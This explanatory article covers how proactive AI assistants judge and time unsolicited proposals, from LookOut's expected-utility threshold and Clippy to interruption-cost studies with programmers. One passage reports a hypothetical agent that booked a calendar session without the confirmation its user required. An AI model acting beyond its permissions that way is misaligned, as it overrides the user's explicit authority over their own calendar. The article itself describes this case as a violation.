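# How a proactive personal AI agent can judge its own proposals before bothering the user

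## What a proactive agent has to decide before it speaks

A *proactive agent* is an AI system that starts work or offers help without being asked. Most AI assistants wait for instructions, but a proactive agent monitors some part of a person's life, such as an inbox, a calendar or a screen, and looks for things to do there. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these agents from other systems by who makes the choice to act. An alarm goes off unprompted, but it is not proactive because the user chose the time in advance. A proactive agent has to decide for itself whether to step in or stay silent.

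Suppose a proactive agent has access to an office worker's mail, calendar and files. On Tuesday morning an airline emails that Thursday's flight will leave two hours late, and the agent finds that the worker would now land during a client meeting. By noon it has also found a subscription about to renew, a report with two conflicting totals and an untidy folder. Each can become a *proposal*, which is an unsolicited suggestion, offer or request for approval that the agent could put to the user. The *proposer* is the model, or the part of the system, that generates proposals.

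A language model can easily generate ideas of this kind. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes Gumbo, a working assistant that resembles the imagined one. Gumbo takes screenshots of the user's computer and turns them into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. Every time it forms a new statement, it prompts a language model for five suggestions. Nobody could read everything such a system produces, so it needs a way to choose what to show. A *judge* scores each proposal before the user sees it. The judge may be a rule, a small classifier, a second model or the proposer itself. A *gate* then shows the proposal, holds it back or drops it, depending on the score. The judge and gate together make up the *filter*.

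### Good, wanted and well timed

Whether to raise the flight problem is really several decisions, and an agent can get one of them wrong while getting the others right.

The agent has to decide whether its idea is any good. An apparent overlap in the calendar may be an artefact of time zones, or the client may already have cancelled. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a Google Labs paper on programming assistants, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) say a reviewer should be able to trace every suggestion back to the files, messages or logs that support it. A proposal based on a sound observation can still be poor if it is vague. The agent's instructions in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulation for testing assistants, include an example of this. An offer to find a time for a meeting with Bob is specific enough to accept, while an offer to "help with Bob's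 email" leaves the user to work out what the agent would do.

Even a good idea may be one this user does not want. Our office worker might prefer to sort things out with the client by phone. Past behaviour is only a partial guide to what the user wants, because some of the most valuable ideas concern things the user never thought to look for. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) makes this argument for proactive help, but also warns that raising such possibilities can misdirect or overwhelm people.

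Preferences about the help itself vary too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on four simulated users based on anonymised characters from two television comedies. Each user has settings for 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, including how much it may do without approval and when it may make contact. Of the 56 pairs of user and aspect, 18 have one setting at work and another in private life. That proportion comes from invented users, but it illustrates why a single switch for "more" or "fewer" notifications is crude. Agents with memory systems that searched past conversations were no better at choosing the right setting than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files did better, but they also applied preferences in the wrong situations. Even when they had the correct preference, the models often fell back on their default behaviour.

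The agent also has to decide when to speak. The flight is two days away, and the user is giving a presentation until eleven. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes experiments from 2000 and 2001 in which people found the same interruption less disruptive at some phases of a task than at others. It was less disruptive right after a task ended in one experiment, and at the very beginning of a task in another. In the decision model of Tang and colleagues, silence includes the option of speaking later with better information, so the agent has to compare speaking now with the best it could do by waiting. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests when models join a group chat, reports that they tend to speak too early.

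### Preparing, suggesting or acting

Finally, the agent has to decide how far to go. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent *prepares* when it gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything, *suggests* when it presents its help for review, and *executes* when it acts without further confirmation. In the flight example, preparing means finding free slots and drafting a note to the client, suggesting means showing the user that draft, and executing means sending it.

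An agent can prepare work without interrupting the user. Oh and colleagues point out that work which does not justify an interruption now may still be worth doing with spare computing time and presenting later. Gumbo, similarly, inferred that a user needed a suit for a friend's wedding in Chicago and could look up rental shops before saying anything, though it stopped short of irreversible steps such as placing the order. The user then receives a list of shops instead of advice to look for some. But preparation uses computing power, may require the agent to read more private material, and produces results that somebody still has to check.

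An unsolicited suggestion has to be worth the user's attention, while a permission request concerns an action the agent is ready to take, and that action has to be safe and authorised. Oh and colleagues give an example of an action that is useful but not authorised. A user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before it adds a review session or a reminder to the calendar. One day the agent proposes a 15-minute session, says it has changed nothing, and waits for an answer. Two days later it books a similar session and reports the booking afterwards. The second session is as useful as the first and doesn't clash with anything, but the agent broke its instructions by booking it without confirmation.

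Tang and colleagues make this a hard constraint in their model, so no amount of expected benefit can make up for a missing permission. The system keeps a record of verified permissions, and a guess that the user would probably agree does not count as one.

A filter can drop a weak suggestion at the risk of losing only its benefit, but if it drops a permission request, the action must stay blocked, or the agent will act without consent. A system that sends too many permission requests needs a fix other than filtering, such as standing permissions with a stated purpose and an expiry date. Suggestions and permission requests both draw on the same user's attention, and both can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention and accept or dismiss requests without weighing them. This happens with the permission prompts of coding agents such as Claude Code.

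### Forty ideas, four of them good

Some invented but plausible numbers show what a filter has to achieve. Suppose the agent has 40 ideas a day, of which 4 are good, meaning that they are sound and this user wants them. Each good idea saves 10 minutes if the user sees it. Each proposal shown, good or bad, has an *interruption cost* of 1.5 minutes, which covers the time to read it, the time to get back to work, and any errors and annoyance that follow.

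With no filter, the user gains 40 minutes a day from the good proposals but spends 60 reading all the proposals, good and bad, for a net loss of 20 minutes. A filter that passes 75% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones shows the user 3 good proposals and 3.6 bad ones on an average day. The user then gains 30 minutes and spends 9.9 reading, for a net gain of about 20 minutes.

| Policy | Proposals shown | Of these, good | Minutes gained | Minutes spent | Net |
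|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 40 | 4 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Show nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter (75% of good, 10% of bad) | 6.6 | 3 | 30 | 9.9 | +20.1 |
| Perfect filter | 4 | 4 | 40 | 6 | +34 |

The filter makes two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a proposal the agent shows but the user does not want, and there are 3.6 of those a day. A *miss* is a proposal the user would have wanted but the agent held back or never made, and the filter causes one a day. *Precision*, the share of shown proposals that the user wanted, is 3 out of 6.6, or 45%. *Recall*, the share of wanted proposals that the agent showed, is 75%.

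More than half of what reaches the user is unwanted, even though the filter stops nine bad ideas in ten, because good ideas are scarce. The filter lets through a tenth of the 36 bad ideas, or 3.6 on average, and three quarters of the 4 good ones, or 3. If 20 of the 40 ideas were good, the same filter would show 15 good proposals and 2 bad ones, for a precision of 88%. To reach 90% precision with only 4 good ideas in 40, and still show 3 of them, the filter could let through only one bad idea every three days, or less than 1% of the bad ideas.

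Generating more ideas can make the agent less useful. Suppose it doubles its output to 80 ideas but still has only 4 good ones. The filter then shows 10.6 proposals a day, precision falls to 28%, and the user's net gain shrinks to 14 minutes.

The scarcity of real needs also distorts the most obvious measure of a judge, the percentage of ideas it classifies correctly. A judge that rejects everything classifies 36 of 40 ideas correctly, or 90%, while the filter that saves the user 20 minutes a day classifies 88.5% correctly. Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report first how common real needs are, then precision, recall and the number of false interventions per hour. The example filter produces a false alarm about every two and a quarter hours in an eight-hour day.

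Measured in time alone, 45% precision is acceptable. With these figures, a proposal saves more time than it takes, on average, whenever its chance of being good exceeds 15%. The calendar assistant LookOut applied this kind of cost-benefit threshold in 1999. But the result depends on the estimate that each interruption takes 1.5 minutes of the user's time. If each took a little over four and a half minutes, the filter's whole benefit would disappear. The calculation also assumes that the sixth proposal of the day is as disruptive as the first, and that the user keeps reading them all.

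Shaikh and colleagues ran into the last problem with Gumbo. A language model estimated each suggestion's chance of being useful, its benefit and the harm a mistake would do, and Gumbo showed the suggestion if interrupting had a higher expected value than not interrupting. Suggestions would still "pour through". The researchers attributed this to the rule treating each decision as independent, when the value of one more suggestion depends on how many others the user is seeing at the time. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute. That would still allow 480 suggestions in eight hours, so the limit prevents bursts, but the choice of suggestions still depends almost entirely on the model's scores.

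### Who judges, what it predicts and who pays

Three questions apply to any such filter, whether it is in a 1990s calendar program or an always-on assistant from 2026.

Some designs separate the component that judges proposals from the one that makes them. *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) describes an early office assistant with a separate layer that identifies helpful actions and determines when they are appropriate. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant with a decision module that uses a written memory of when and how its user wants help. Gumbo instead uses the same language model to write suggestions and estimate their worth. This is simple and needs no training data, but the scores can be inflated by *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants.

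The judge can be trained or prompted to predict whether a need exists, whether the user will click "accept", or whether the user will end up better off. Clicks are the easiest to record, but Tang and colleagues caution that a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults or from approaching people who accept easily. Whatever the judge predicts, a gate with a numerical threshold needs *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, users should want 70% of the proposals scored at 70%.

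A model that accurately estimates how well it understands a person's circumstances may still be poor at predicting whether that person wants a suggestion about them. Shaikh and colleagues found good evidence of the first ability when they asked 18 people to check statements that their system had inferred from their email. The people judged 76% of the statements accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence score, and when the scores were wrong, they were usually too low.

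A false alarm bothers the user immediately, but the user can dismiss it, which leaves a record. A miss leaves no record, because a system that stayed silent cannot observe whether its help would have been welcome. A judge that learns only from users' reactions to the proposals they saw will therefore learn a lot about false alarms but very little about misses. Tang and colleagues suggest running randomised trials, where safe and ethical, in which chance sometimes decides whether the agent speaks. Mistaken actions can also affect people who never installed the agent, such as a client whose meeting the agent moved.

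### An old problem with a new actor

Tao An's *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of intervention timing for always-on assistants, describes two lines of research that have gone on "almost without citing each other". Work on interruptibility from 1999 to 2017 rigorously analysed the harm of interrupting people, but the systems of the time could do little once they had someone's attention. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 can do useful work, and their designers have rediscovered parts of the earlier analysis, some as a penalty for false alarms and others as mental load. An organises both literatures around the rule that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. The survey identifies evaluation as the main obstacle, because open-ended assistance has no agreed, validated outcome against which to train or test that rule.

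The separation is incomplete. Eric Horvitz, who wrote the 1999 paper on LookOut, is a co-author of the Gumbo study, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, bases its treatment of timing directly on the older work. Bui and Evangelopoulos also start from Horvitz's principles. The gap looks wider in products. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed the public documentation of five widely used coding agents in the spring of 2026 and found none that described a meaningful calculation of how much an interruption would burden the user or listed staying silent as an action the agent could choose.

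## LookOut (1999): weighing expected help against interruption

LookOut was an experimental add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Eric Horvitz used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to illustrate twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program can start a task. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

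LookOut saved users a modest amount of work. Without it, a user had to open the calendar, find the right day and type in the time and subject. LookOut extracted these details from the message, and could interpret "tomorrow" in an email written yesterday as today. The user could correct the draft appointment before saving it.

LookOut used a text classifier to estimate whether the user wanted help. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. The classifier ran before the program worked out dates and times, so LookOut made this estimate before it had a suggestion to offer. An agent like Gumbo instead writes its suggestions first and then scores them.

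### From four outcomes to one threshold

LookOut follows decision theory by choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Apart from those that involve asking the user, there are four possible outcomes. The user either has the goal of scheduling something (G) or does not (¬G), and the system either acts (A) or does not (¬A). Each outcome has a utility, such as u(A,¬G) for acting when the user has no such goal.

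If p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the email, the expected utilities are:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, is the point where the lines cross. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives:

p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

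The first bracket is the benefit of acting when the user wants help, B. The second is the harm of acting when the user does not, C. So pB = (1 − p)C, and therefore:

p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose a wanted offer is worth 7 minutes to the user, and every offer, wanted or not, costs 2 minutes of attention. Measured against staying silent, the outcomes in minutes are:

| | User wants help | User does not |
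|---|---|---|
| Offer | 7 − 2 = 5 | −2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

B is 5 and C is 2, so the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. The user loses the 2 minutes either way, so B and C add up to the full 7 minutes, and the threshold is the time lost to an offer divided by the offer's value. An email with a probability of 0.4 justifies an offer, since the expected gain is 0.4 × 7 − 2, or 0.8 minutes.

If the user is busy and an offer takes 5 minutes of their time, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. The same email now produces an expected loss of 2.2 minutes, so the system should not make the offer. If an offer takes 8 minutes, the user loses a minute overall even when they are certain to want the help, so the system should never offer it.

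Horvitz expected the utilities to change with circumstances. When the user is concentrating deeply on another task, an unwanted action is worse, so the threshold rises. A large screen lowers it, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry can also lower it, because silence is then more harmful if the user needs help. If silence in that case wasted 3 minutes of the user's time instead of none, B would rise from 5 to 8 and the original threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.20.

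PRISM, a much later filter for language-model agents, uses a version of the same threshold.

### Asking before acting

Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is worth less than doing what the user wanted, because the user has to answer it first. When both are true and the question disturbs the user little enough, asking is the best choice over a middle range of probabilities.

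To put numbers on this, suppose that acting has the values in the table, and that a question takes half a minute whatever the answer. Asking is then worth 4.5 minutes if the user wants help and −0.5 if not, which gives three expected values:

- Silence: 0
- Asking: 5p − 0.5
- Acting: 7p − 2

The system does best to stay silent when the probability is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

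With the option to ask, the system is more cautious in some cases because it asks instead of acting. But it also asks when the probability that the user wants help is between 0.10 and 0.29, where it would otherwise have stayed silent. Near the bottom of that range, about nine questions in ten go to someone who doesn't want help. Asking is still worthwhile by this calculation because each question takes only half a minute, but a person who gets many questions may stop reading them.

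The middle region, where the system asks, can also vanish. For the busy user, suppose an unwanted action wastes 5 minutes and a question takes 1.5. Asking is then worth 2p − 1.5, which is positive only above 0.75, where acting is already better. The system should therefore stay silent up to 0.71 and act above it. That may be reasonable for a draft appointment that the user can close, but not for an action that needs the user's permission.

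Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold chosen by hand still implies a judgement about harms and benefits. In a system that only acts or stays silent, for example, a threshold of 0.5 implies that an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good.

### Learning when to appear

A calendar that opens before the user has finished reading the email is a distraction, even if the user wants it. Horvitz therefore recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up LookOut themselves. As messages got longer, the delay rose slowly at first, then faster, then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a default timing model based on these studies to decide how long to wait.

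LookOut could also fit a model to an individual user. In its learning mode, it estimated how long that person liked to wait from the message lengths and delays stored when they had called it up. A user who preferred something simpler could set a fixed delay.

The classifier could also keep learning. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading an email, LookOut stored the message as relevant to scheduling, and users could choose when it retrained on the stored examples. Unlike many proactive agents, LookOut could detect some of its own misses, because a user who wanted the calendar and got no offer would probably open it anyway, and LookOut would record that.

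Several of the principles concern what happens when the system guesses wrong. When the system is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week or month, and the user could continue from there. If it failed to offer help, the user could click an icon that was always on the screen.

LookOut could also speak through an animated character and listen for a spoken answer. If the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and left. It waited longer when the estimated probability was high, or when it heard a sound such as "hmmm" that suggested the user was thinking. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a "courteous butler". Because the user could ignore an offer without effort, a mistaken offer was less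 disruptive, so under the rule LookOut could speak at a lower probability.

The paper does not compare people working with and without LookOut. It makes a case for the design but does not establish how much time the system saved or how often users welcomed its offers.

### What Clippy left out

LookOut followed Lumière, an earlier Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to infer what help a person needed while using a program such as the Excel spreadsheet. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that covered about 40 problems in Excel. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain facts affect one another's probabilities. If the user paused after searching through several menus, the model raised the probability that they wanted help, but allowed that something else might have distracted them.

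Before building it, the researchers tested whether human experts could do the job. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it difficult. Bad advice misled users, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then took this activity as confirmation of their guesses and gave more advice along the same lines. With experience, they became more conservative and began their advice with conditions such as "if you are trying to…".

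A judge that learns from accepted proposals can be misled in the same way.

The Excel prototype offered help when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold the user had set. *Lumiere Project*, an account on Horvitz's website, describes a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more" that appeared with every offer. The offer came in a small window that did not interrupt typing, and it disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it. The prototype did not repeat the offer until its estimate of the user's most likely needs changed. It could also save its recommendations for the end of the session.

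In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character in its Office 97 programs. The default character was a paperclip, soon known as Clippy. Fortune (2016) describes it as "almost universally reviled" and reports that Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001.

Clippy used Lumière's methods to interpret requests for help, and it covered far more topics than the prototype, with models of up to thousands of user goals in each program. But Horvitz and colleagues list much that the product left out. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's skill. It considered only a few simple, recent actions, and when the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. Most importantly for unrequested help, it did not use the probability that the user needed assistance, or the expected utility of offering it, to decide when to step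 in, and it gave the Bayesian results only to users who asked.

According to Horvitz, the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to decide when Clippy would appear unasked with tips. The researchers worried that this would distract people and hoped later versions would adopt their method and their unobtrusive windows.

Steven Sinofsky, who then worked on Office, gives a different account in the Clippy chapter of *Hardcore Software*. He says that deciding when the Assistant should appear was the hardest part, and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions. He also objects to Horvitz's later complaint that the product used too little of the research, and considers the Assistant as much the researchers' work as the Office team's.

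The two accounts disagree about whether a better model would have prevented Clippy's failure. The shipped product never used the expected-utility trigger, so its failure is not evidence against that rule. But the rule might still have failed in Office, where the system had to distinguish among thousands of goals, while LookOut had to detect only one.

What Sinofsky calls "the mistake" shows how the rule differs from a simple trigger. If someone started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered help. That guess was probably correct, but the p in Horvitz's formula is the probability that the user wants the service, and most people can write a letter without help. The offer was also worth little to those who accepted, since it opened a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. The low probability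 and the low value are both reasons to stay silent, however certain the system is about what the user is doing.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which LookOut may not have had. Half the messages in its initial training set were about scheduling, a higher share than in most inboxes. If only one email in ten calls for the calendar, but the classifier's scores reflect the even split in its training data, a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) is too high. Correcting for the real proportion divides the odds by nine, which gives a probability of about 0.31. In the earlier example, LookOut would open the calendar when it should have asked. Retraining on the user's own mail could reduce the error, but Horvitz reports no check of LookOut's calibration.

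The agent also needs an estimate of how much an interruption would harm the user. This loss and the offer's benefit can be measured in any common unit, because only their ratio affects the threshold, but an error in that ratio matters a great deal. For an offer with a 7-minute benefit, a designer who assumes an interruption loses the user 2 minutes would set the threshold at 0.29. If it actually loses them 4, the threshold should be 0.57. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) handles uncertainty about the user's state by averaging. The system estimates the probability of each state of attention, multiplies it by the loss an alert would cause in that state, and adds up the results. If an offer has a 70% chance of losing the user 2 minutes and a 30% chance of losing them 5, the expected loss is 2.9 minutes and the threshold for the same benefit is 0.41.

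Someone still has to set the costs. Microsoft's later Notification Platform weighed the value of information against the cost of interruption and, according to Microsoft's page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, assigned a dollar value to every incoming item. But the cost of an interruption varied from person to person in a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues, described in *Intelligent Notification Systems*. Some people might not mind interruptions at work that others would find very disruptive. Later research, including work on programmers, has measured some of these costs directly.

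Even if its probabilities and utilities are exactly right, LookOut's rule, like Gumbo's, treats each offer as if it were the only one. An unwanted offer today may make the user less likely to read tomorrow's, and a good one may have the opposite effect. Suppose the system's offers over the next month are worth 100 minutes to the user, and each unwanted offer reduces that by 1%, or one minute. In the original example, an offer with a 0.35 probability of being wanted gains the user 0.45 minutes on average. But it also has a 65% chance of losing a minute of future benefit, which turns the average gain into a loss of 0.2 minutes. The threshold for making an offer therefore rises from 0.29 to 0.375. The size of this correction depends on how quickly people lose interest, which the four utilities do not capture.

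A group at the University of Southern California had a similar problem with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that helped researchers with daily tasks such as organising meetings. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a technical guide, reports that one assistant delayed one meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time, because it made each choice separately without accounting for the growing nuisance.

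One remedy is to evaluate sequences of decisions. The Electric Elves researchers did this with Markov decision processes, a mathematical method that values a choice partly by the situations it leads to. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) reports that assistants using this method ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to hand control to a person. Some users still wanted to influence the reasoning, for example to make sure the assistant left certain decisions to them.

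## Suggestions to programmers at work: what an interruption costs

LookOut's rule requires a figure for how much an interruption disrupts the user, which Horvitz left to the designer. Researchers have since tried to measure this, often with programmers, who keep a lot of detail in mind and whose editors can log much of what they do. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called ProAIDE in professional developers' everyday work. ProAIDE suggested improvements to the quality of their code without being asked.

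ProAIDE ran inside Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. It could offer a suggestion when a developer asked the editor's AI for a change in unclear terms, rejected an edit the AI had written, or committed code (recorded a set of changes in the project's history). ProAIDE then showed a small notice, and the developer could open the suggestion in a chat panel, dismiss the notice or ignore it. An earlier version opened the chat panel by itself, which developers found intrusive.

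The participants worked on their own projects for five days, and ProAIDE made 229 offers. Participants opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear request, and 31% of the 39 that followed a rejected edit. They dismissed 62% of these last offers, and one participant said they felt "like advertisement".

Opening a suggestion only shows that the developer was willing to look at it. Of the 15 people who answered the final survey, 27% rated the chat suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The number of active computers fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the steady rate of engagement over the week may partly reflect who kept using the tool.

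Kuo and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to timing, since a commit marks the end of a piece of work, but the three kinds of offer also differed in other ways. Someone who has just rejected the AI's edit has a reason to doubt its next suggestion, whenever it comes. Developers opened almost as many offers after an unclear request, which comes in the middle of a task, as they did after a commit. At that point they had just asked the AI for help, which may matter as much as having finished something.

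In the study, developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to suggested code in chats that ProAIDE had started and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. This compares unrequested help with requested help, so it cannot show that well-timed suggestions are quicker to read than badly timed ones. The chats also contained different types of suggestions. Example snippets made up 42% of those in chats developers started and 15% in ProAIDE's chats, where most were patches that the developer could apply directly. The researchers measured the time until someone accepted or copied the code, which leaves out unused suggestions and the time it took to get back to work.

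### Why a break is a better moment

A programmer tracing a bug may be remembering which value is wrong, where it could have changed and what to check next. Little of this is on the screen. If a suggestion appears, the programmer has to stop to read it, decide what to do and then reconstruct the earlier train of thought. The delay between finishing with the interruption and resuming the original task is called the *resumption lag*.

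A programmer interrupted just after a commit has less to reconstruct, because the finished work is on record and the next piece has not begun. Bailey and Konstan (2006) describe the general hypothesis that people release mental resources when they finish one task and allocate them again when they start the next, so an interruption between tasks should be less disruptive.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested a similar idea within tasks. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer work and note where each step began and ended. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries that most people agreed on. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. During some of these tasks, a news item filled the screen at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one, and the student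 had to choose a headline for it.

The students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the news item came at the worst moment than when it came at the best. They also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. But part of the annoyance had a simpler cause than mental load. In the video task, the worst moment was during the clip, so the news item covered the film on the screen that the student was about to summarise.

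Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag, though the software logged events only to the nearest second and could have missed small differences. In an experiment described in *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity*, however, people programming a video recorder resumed fastest when the interruption came just before a new stage of the task. Still, a system that waits for a break is more likely to reduce annoyance than to save time.

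### The 23-minute figure

Popular accounts often give a much larger estimate of the time lost. UC Irvine, summarising an article in *Forbes*, credits its researcher Gloria Mark with finding that people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" after an interruption. If every interruption lost that much time, a proposal that saved 10 minutes would never be worth showing to a busy user.

Mark described the measurement in an interview with Gallup. Researchers followed 36 office workers for three days and timed everything they did. The workers resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, on average 23 minutes and 15 seconds after leaving it. In between, they typically worked on about two other tasks. The average therefore includes any useful work they did before returning to a task, and it does not measure how long they then needed to concentrate again.

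In a field study, *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks and divided this kind of delay into stages. When people switched to their email after an alert, they spent about nine and a half minutes on email and other diversions before reopening any of the programs they had left. They then took about 16 more minutes to settle back into the original task. For instant messages, the first stage lasted about 8 minutes and the second 11 to 12.

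These are also elapsed times, and they varied widely. They include time spent answering the email, which may have been worth doing, and moving among other programs. The study had no comparison group working without alerts, and everyone interviewed said they habitually checked email anyway, so an alert may have brought forward a break they would soon have taken.

People finished paragraphs at a much higher rate after an alert arrived, apparently to leave their work tidy before switching. In 59% of cases they waited at least 15 seconds before turning to an email alert, with an average delay of seven and a half minutes. But those who waited took almost as long to settle back into their work as those who switched at once, 15 minutes 50 seconds against 16 minutes 33 seconds. Any benefit from finishing a step first did not appear in these times.

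People returned sooner to windows that remained mostly visible. A proposal that covers the user's work may therefore prolong the interruption, because seeing the work could remind them to go back to it.

Bui and Evangelopoulos cite recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on security or a program's overall design. Programmers may take longer to resume complicated work because they have more to reconstruct. An agent that assumes one average recovery time will be too cautious during simple jobs and too intrusive during difficult ones.

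### Faster work and more stress

Interrupted people can even work faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German students, to play a personnel manager answering a backlog of email. Each person answered one set of 12 messages without interruption and two sets while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. In one of those two sets the supervisor asked about personnel matters, and in the other about unrelated subjects, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

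| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The interrupted participants answered the emails about 10% faster, with no more errors and no loss of politeness. The researchers subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions, so these participants did not necessarily finish sooner overall. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose. The interrupted participants also experienced more stress after only about 20 minutes, and the experiment could not show whether they would have adapted or become more strained over a longer period.

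In the experiment, questions on the same subject as the task were just as stressful as unrelated ones. A proactive agent may therefore still cause stress when its suggestion is about the code on the screen, although office workers in Mark's earlier study described interruptions on the same subject as helpful.

Experiments with proactive programming assistants show a similar gap between output and experience. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute programming sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with a proactive version. The researchers assigned each student to one of three proactive versions. The first offered three suggestions at a time, with at least 20 seconds between batches. The second also let the student preview a suggested change in the code. The third, a "persistent" version, waited only 5 seconds, offered five suggestions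 at a time and had less guidance in its prompts.

Students passed 12% to 18% more test cases with the proactive versions. The persistent version raised the number by about 12%, almost the same as the version with previews, so the test results alone would have given a company little reason to reduce the number of suggestions. But only 47% of the students who used the persistent version preferred it to ordinary chat, compared with 80% for the version with previews and 90% for the plain proactive version. Many users of the persistent version called it distracting or annoying.

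The experiment does not isolate the benefit of taking the initiative, because only the proactive versions could see the student's code. Some students said they preferred the proactive version for this reason. An assistant that read the code but waited for questions might have produced part of the same gain.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 participants each use three versions of a programming agent. The first responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but showed where it was working with a visible cursor and could hold separate conversations beside particular lines of code. Participants spent 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the first version, and about 19 or 20 seconds with the other two.

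Participants did not finish their tasks any faster, and they felt more disrupted. On average, they rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 for the version that waited, 4.6 for the proactive version without a cursor and 3.8 for the proactive version with one. Sometimes the agent began changing code while the participant was still typing or had moved on to something else. Half the participants came to rely on the agent and mainly reviewed its code, and some worried that they no longer understood the program well enough to maintain it.

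### Working out when someone is free

To avoid interrupting at a bad moment, an agent has to infer the user's state from what it can observe. Chen and colleagues used simple timers. Their assistant stayed quiet while a student was typing or reading an earlier suggestion, and treated a five-second pause as a chance to help. If the student ran the program and got an error, the assistant offered help immediately.

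Pu and colleagues also tried treating inactivity as a sign that the user had attention to spare, but this worked poorly. Participants who had stopped typing were often thinking through a hard problem, and they preferred to ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve it. Showing suggestions during pauses may have worked better in the student experiment because they appeared as one-line summaries that were easy to ignore.

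Events with a clear meaning were better signals. Participants engaged with 67% of the agent's interventions that followed a program run and 73% of those that followed a change of several lines. Debugging accounted for 26% of all interactions with the agent but only 7% of the disruptions, while writing new code accounted for 38% of the interactions and 33% of the disruptions. A programmer who has just run a failing test has stopped to look at the result and expects information.

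The same action can mean different things from different people. The agent treated a comment in the code as a possible request, but one participant wrote comments only as private notes. Others selected lines of code to focus their own attention, and the agent took this as an invitation. Even at a natural break in the work, the agent needs something useful to say. Participants ignored about half the messages it sent after they completed a block of code. Many of these messages just acknowledged the work and asked whether they needed anything else.

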